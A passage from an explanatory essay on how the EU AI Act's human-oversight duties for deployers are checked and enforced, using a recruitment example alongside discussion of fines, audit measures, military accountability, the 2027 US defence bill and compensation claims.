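| Changed 60 ranks without opening the applications | Give a warning |
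| Skipped the required checks and accepted 60 ranks | Give a warning |
| Moved a cousin up and recorded a false reason | Discipline or dismiss the recruiter |

The two warnings matter most. Many managers would notice the 60 changes and overlook the 60 unread acceptances, although the recruiter neglected the same duty in both cases. The shelf the forklift driver knocked over does not belong in the table, because how the driver performed in the first week has no bearing on whether the recruiter read the CV properly.

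Retraining can become a punishment for overriding, rather than a way to maintain standards, when a manager sends only the most frequent overriders for retesting. The armed forces place every controller who fails an evaluation under the same supervision. The firm could likewise give its detection test to every recruiter and leave pay unchanged in the meantime.

It is a difficult case when a recruiter overrides the software because they disagree with the firm's own criteria. Suppose the firm requires night work, and a recruiter keeps moving up applicants who cannot do it because they think the requirement is unfair. The software has applied the criterion correctly, so the recruiter is changing the firm's policy rather than correcting an error. The firm may insist on its policy. If the recruiter believes the requirement unlawfully disadvantages parents or disabled applicants, the right step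 is to report it, and the law protects reports better than overrides.

The firm should also decide in advance who bears the burden of proof if a recruiter suffers a disadvantage soon after an override. It could borrow the whistleblower rule, which would require the manager to show that the reason was unrelated to the override. Citing a missing note from six weeks earlier would not be very convincing if the manager had ignored everyone else's missing notes.

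Promises like these are easy to write and difficult for outsiders to verify. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that an observer can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can really overturn an output. A penalty for overriding is even harder to see when it takes the form of a slightly smaller bonus. A large employer could look for such a penalty by comparing the pay rises of overseers who did equally well in the detection test but changed different numbers of outputs. The logistics firm has only three recruiters, too few for the comparison to prove anything, so it would do better to keep override counts out of appraisals.

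## How the duties are checked and enforced

Suppose it is the spring of 2028 and Article 26(2) applies to recruitment. The depot manager has again ignored a recruiter's correction and invited the software's original top 20, so the forklift driver gets a standard rejection. The firm has probably breached the article, because its overseers have no authority that the depots respect, but it will face no consequences unless someone finds out.

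### Who could find out

The firm must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but the driver can't learn from a rejection email that a recruiter disagreed with the ranking. Article 86 lets the driver obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the driver considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems.

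An honest explanation would expose the firm, because it would have to include the fact that a recruiter's correction had no effect. But the firm writes the explanation itself, and Article 86 gives the driver no right to inspect the logs behind it. The driver should at least be able to get the score by requesting their personal data under the GDPR.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the national bodies that check products already on the market. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a trade union could complain on the driver's behalf. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Data protection law gives complainants stronger rights, because they can go to court if the authority ignores their complaint for three months.

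A works council may notice more than an applicant can. In German companies with more than 20 employees, the employer must inform the council before each hire and show it the application documents, including those of rejected candidates. The council could therefore compare the driver's CV with those of the people the depot invited. German law also presumes that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI. In many other member states, employee representatives only have a right to be informed and consulted.

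The recruiters already know about the breach and can report it with the whistleblower protection described earlier.

Article 77 separately lets equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents that the Act requires, if they need them for their own work. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test. They cannot impose the Act's fines. The Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal would have sent their document requests through the market surveillance authority, so they should check the consolidated text before writing to a firm directly.

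The market surveillance authority has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, open an investigation on its own initiative and inspect premises without notice, and the firm must cooperate. It could ask for the provider's instructions, the system's logs, the recruiters' training records and work schedules, and the document that delegates authority to them.

Some of these records may not exist. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs, but not a written record of how they chose, trained or empowered their overseers. The minimum period for keeping the logs is six months. If the driver complains in the seventh month, the firm may have lawfully deleted them, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

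### Deployers that must describe their oversight in advance

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers most Annex III uses by public bodies and by private companies that provide public services. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

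The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain how the deployer will implement human oversight in line with the provider's instructions and respond if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

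A city council that ranked applicants with the same software would have to file an assessment, but the logistics firm would not, because moving goods for paying customers is not normally a public service. Data protection law will probably require the firm to assess the risks of processing applicants' data, but that assessment has no section specifically on overseers.

The oversight section of an Article 27 assessment can be very thin. A council could arguably meet the requirement by writing "Trained recruiters review the ranking and may change it", and it does not need the authority's approval before it starts using the system. An inspector would learn much more from the number of applications, the minutes available for each, and which post can reverse a recruiter's decision. The fines in Article 99(4) cover breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for not filing depends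 on national law.

### The fine, and who can impose it

An authority that finds a breach of Article 26(2) can order the firm to correct it. National rules may also provide for warnings. Under Article 99(4), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

| Deployer's annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
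|---|---|---|
| €40 million, small or medium-sized | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

These are maximum fines, and ignoring a single recruiter would hardly justify the full amount. The authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional, and what the firm did to limit the damage. A depot manager's email announcing that recruiters' changes do not count would make a fine more likely and probably larger. Giving the authority misleading answers is a separate breach with a lower maximum fine.

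Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. Under a similar rule in the GDPR, Germany exempts most public authorities from fines, while Ireland allows fines of up to €1 million on public bodies that do not compete with private companies. If states follow the same pattern for AI, a logistics firm could be fined for a breach that a city council commits with the same software without being fined.

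Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Those that have acted chose different models. Spain created a new agency for AI, Ireland named 15 authorities in September 2025, and Finland's law, in force since January 2026, divides the work among existing regulators. The Act also requires states to give their authorities enough money and enough staff who understand AI and fundamental rights. Designation does not prove that an authority has either, or that it is working. No state has enforced the deployer's oversight duty, because it does not apply anywhere yet.

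Market surveillance also developed around physical products such as toys, which an inspector can buy and test in a laboratory. Inspectors cannot check a firm's staffing arrangements that way.

### What a file can prove

An inspector who visits the logistics firm will probably be given three training certificates, an organisation chart and a log in which recruiters have marked thousands of rankings as "reviewed". These records may all be genuine, but they would look almost the same whether the recruiters checked every application carefully or clicked a button without reading anything.

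Bauer calls such procedures a poor proxy for the ability to override a system, and cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with that assistance. An inspector would not have predicted from their medical qualifications which scans they would get wrong. Bauer also argues that people become worse at noticing errors when the system is good, so the overseers of an accurate system may be the least prepared for its rare mistakes.

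Better records can solve part of this problem. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) considers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a human could have intervened. A record can support such a finding only if it identifies the events in legally relevant terms and includes the relationship between them that the answer depends on. For intervention, the record must show what authority the person had at the moment of decision and how long they had to use it, which even a tamper-proof log may omit.

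A typical entry in the firm's log might consist of a time, a user number and the word "confirmed". To show that the recruiter could have changed the ranking, the firm would also need to record:

- when the recruiter opened the application and when the interview list closed;
- which powers the recruiter held at that moment, and whether the recruiter's qualification was current;
- whether anyone later reversed the decision, and whom the depot actually invited.

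Only the last item exposes the depot manager. The recruiter had authority on paper, so a record of formal powers alone would support the firm's defence.

Janssen claims only that such information is necessary, since a firm can enter false data or keep perfect records of incompetent work. The criterion also excludes questions about many decisions taken together, such as whether a ranking discriminates. Janssen has designed an experiment in which one panel of experts works from bare logs, another from logs that also show how events are connected, and a third from records that include both these connections and legal categories. If the first panel does as well as the third on findings about how events are related, the theory is wrong or trivial. The July 2026 report contains no results.

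### A model of penalties in contracts

Nobody can see whether a company's staff are able to oversee AI, so the company could back its claim that they are with money. Bauer's September 2026 preprint models this idea. In the model, a service provider, such as an audit firm or a radiology service, sells work done with AI and promises that skilled people oversee it. If the work fails and the client can prove it, the provider pays an agreed multiple of the loss. This payment is contractual and separate from the penalties under Article 99. The question is how high a multiple the courts will enforce.

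The multiple has to exceed one because clients cannot prove every failure. Suppose a client could normally prove 85% of failures. If the person checking the work uses the same AI model that produced it, the check may miss the same mistakes, and suppose this reduces the chance of proof by 40%. To compensate the client fully on average, the payment must be

*1 ÷ (0.85 × 0.6) ≈ 1.96 times the loss.*

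If courts enforce less than that, or the provider cannot afford it, the promise no longer distinguishes skilled providers from unskilled ones.

English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer assumes that a court could accept the preservation of human skill as such an interest. If it does, the court enforces the highest multiple the law allows, and otherwise it awards only the actual loss. Bauer sets the highest multiple at four for England, based on a case about interest on an overdue loan. The model's most important assumption is that a court recognises the interest only if promises backed by such penalties would distinguish skilled providers from others at the multiple people expect courts to enforce.

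Expectations then become self-fulfilling. If people expect courts to award twice the loss on average, about 46% of the cases in Bauer's calibration meet the condition. Courts award four times the loss in those cases and one times the loss in the rest, which averages 2.38, so expectations rise. If people expect 1.5 times the loss, only about 1% of cases meet the condition, the average award is 1.03 times the loss, and expectations fall. The tipping point is 1.77. If the expected multiple starts above that, it rises towards four. If it starts below, it falls towards one, which is plain compensation, and at that level no promise certifies anything.

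In the model, a temporary insurance crisis can also do permanent damage. If providers can afford only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, expectations fall below the tipping point and stay there after insurance returns. They recover if the crisis lasts only one period. In other calibrations, the tipping point ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2.

These results follow from the assumptions, and proof-checking software has verified the core of the mathematics. But Bauer calibrated the inputs from legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised the interest in preserving human skill. The assumption about what courts recognise is also hard to accept. A judge deciding whether a clause is excessive normally looks at the contract between two parties, and is unlikely to ask whether similar clauses across the market separate good providers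 from bad ones.

The model would be relevant if the logistics firm paid an agency to screen applications and the agency promised human review. The firm could still avoid much of the dispute by making part of the fee payable only when the agency's reviewers pass a detection test, because the English rule on penalties applies to payments triggered by a breach, not to the price of the service. The model does not fit the firm's own hiring, because rejected applicants have no contract for careful oversight, and it does not help a regulator set a fine.

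### Measures an inspector could use

An inspector could ask for overseers' results instead of their training certificates. But every available measure of those results has weaknesses, and a firm that knows which measure the inspector prefers will be tempted to improve only that one.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rankings that recruiters change | Whether anyone ever disagrees with the software | Recruiters swap candidates in places 60 and 61 |
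| Share of planted errors that recruiters find, and of sound scores they change | Whether they can tell good rankings from bad | The firm plants obvious errors or warns recruiters of the test |
| Time for which each application is open | Whether reading it was possible | Recruiters leave applications open during lunch |
| Errors that a second reader finds among accepted rankings | What routine checks miss | The firm chooses easy files or a friendly reader |
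| Share of changes still in force when invitations go out | Whether recruiters have real authority | The depot invites the extra candidates but never considers them |

The override rate is easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose the software ranks 1,000 applicants and gets 50 of them wrong. One recruiter corrects those 50, and another changes 50 at random, only two or three of which will be real errors. Both have an override rate of 5%. A rate of zero over thousands of cases should worry an inspector, but a rate above zero means little without evidence of which rankings the recruiter changed.

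Planted errors are a better test of overseers because the tester knows the right answer. During normal work at airports, X-ray software inserts pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, and supervisors record how many the screeners catch. A hiring firm should use invented applications, because altering a real applicant's rank could deny that person an interview. The inspector or an outside evaluator should write some of them, because recruiters may learn to recognise those the firm writes.

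Second readings have to cover enough cases to find errors. If 2% of accepted rankings are wrong, an inspector who checks 50 accepted rankings perfectly still has a 36% chance of finding no error. With 150 readings, the chance falls to 5%. The inspector should choose the files from the complete log.

The last row of the table matters most to the forklift driver. Even if the firm's recruiters found every planted error and spent ten minutes on each application, the depot would still ignore them. The inspector would discover this by comparing the recruiters' final list with the invitations, which takes about an hour and requires no knowledge of AI.

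### How armed forces investigate themselves

Armed forces check oversight by evaluating controllers repeatedly and having senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before they enter service. Few employers could investigate an accident as thoroughly as the armed forces do, because military investigators can order people to appear and know how the equipment works.

The US Air Force separates learning from blame by holding two investigations after a serious accident. The safety investigation looks for causes so that the service can prevent similar accidents. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use the witnesses' protected statements to punish anyone. A second, legal investigation gathers its own evidence for discipline, claims and public release. The Air Force keeps the two separate because a pilot who fears punishment has reason to hide a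 mistake that others could learn from. A firm could apply the same principle by keeping what recruiters say in a review of missed errors out of their personnel files.

The military can discipline officers far above the person at the controls. After the two destroyer collisions of 2017, the Navy removed the admiral who commanded the Seventh Fleet, and the captain of one of the ships pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, the military offence of failing to do one's job. Because junior sailors do not set their own schedules, disciplining senior officers is a reasonable way to deal with poor training and exhausted crews.

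Command responsibility is narrower than this general accountability. It makes commanders criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher threshold for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If software misidentifies a school as a military target and an operator honestly believes it, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, even if the planning was careless.

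Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) stresses that command responsibility and state responsibility apply whether or not a force uses AI. Enforcing them is difficult in practice, because a wrong strike may result from a combination of bad data, a faulty output and a hurried operator, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct how the software produced its recommendation. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times as many as they could process before they had the Maven targeting software. The Trump administration has meanwhile cut the resources for examining civilian harm afterwards.

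Outsiders have little power over how the military enforces these duties. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. The military's own investigation found human errors, equipment failures and breaches of the rules of engagement. Sixteen people received penalties such as reprimands or removal from command, but nobody faced a criminal trial. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent international inquiry and did not get one. The forklift driver can complain to someone outside the logistics firm, but will probably learn less about the firm than the military learned about Kunduz.

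### The American defence bill for 2027

Congress may put some of these checks into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets American defence policy, with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control if it failed. The system would record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in a central repository.

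The draft would also turn the existing departmental policy of reviewing autonomous weapons into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The word "appropriate" comes from the 2023 directive, but a duty to keep records and allow intervention gives an inspector more to check than that word alone.

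Most of the committee's text follows a standalone bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026). That bill requires the Pentagon to sort systems by how much human judgment is needed to reduce the risk to its personnel and to civilians. The committee also took substantial parts from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

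Kelly's own text goes into more detail about people, though the committee did not necessarily adopt every clause. The text would require regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets without the autonomous system, and retraining when software changes. Operators could report an unreliable system or a confusing display "without fear of reprisal". The incident repository would include cases in which a system chose the wrong target but nobody fired. For a firm, the equivalent would be to record the bad rankings its recruiters caught, since those reveal a fault before it keeps anyone from getting an interview.

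Kelly's bill provides for reports to Congress and certification by the Pentagon's director of operational testing, but it sets no fines and gives victims no right to sue. The committee's version would also rely on the director's office, whose funding the administration's budget request would cut by two-thirds.

None of this was law at the end of November 2026. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A vote to open debate on the Senate bill had failed eight days earlier. Democrats blocked it in protest against the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, so they were not rejecting the AI clauses. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise on 28 November, according to Huber (2026), *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*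 If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats will then control the committees, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, which would give the provisions a good chance of returning.

### Claims for compensation

A fine goes to the state, so the forklift driver would need a separate claim to receive any money, and the AI Act does not create one. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove such claims, but withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that no successor is planned. The driver must rely on existing law, which fits this case badly because a company does not usually owe an applicant compensation for reading a CV carelessly.

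A rejected applicant is in a better position if the ranking discriminated. Under German equality law, once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. If it cannot, she can receive up to three months' salary, even if a fair process would also have rejected her. The applicant whom the software marked down for a career break might win such a claim, and a log of unexplained low scores that nobody investigated would help her. She could also claim compensation under the GDPR if the firm's process amounted to an unlawful automated decision, but she would have to prove that it caused her actual damage.

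The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable to people harmed by defects, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

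The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of private data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not qualify, so rejected job applicants cannot claim compensation under it. The directive is aimed at manufacturers, and a deployer is liable as one only in special cases, such as after substantially modifying the product.

It matters much more for an overseer in a hospital. Suppose software misses bleeding on a brain scan because of a defect, and a radiologist with 200 scans to read that day misses it too. Under the directive, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because the radiologist is a third party. The manufacturer may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The hospital's staffing that day would then become evidence, and the manufacturer's lawyers would have a strong reason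 to find out how many minutes the radiologist had for each scan.
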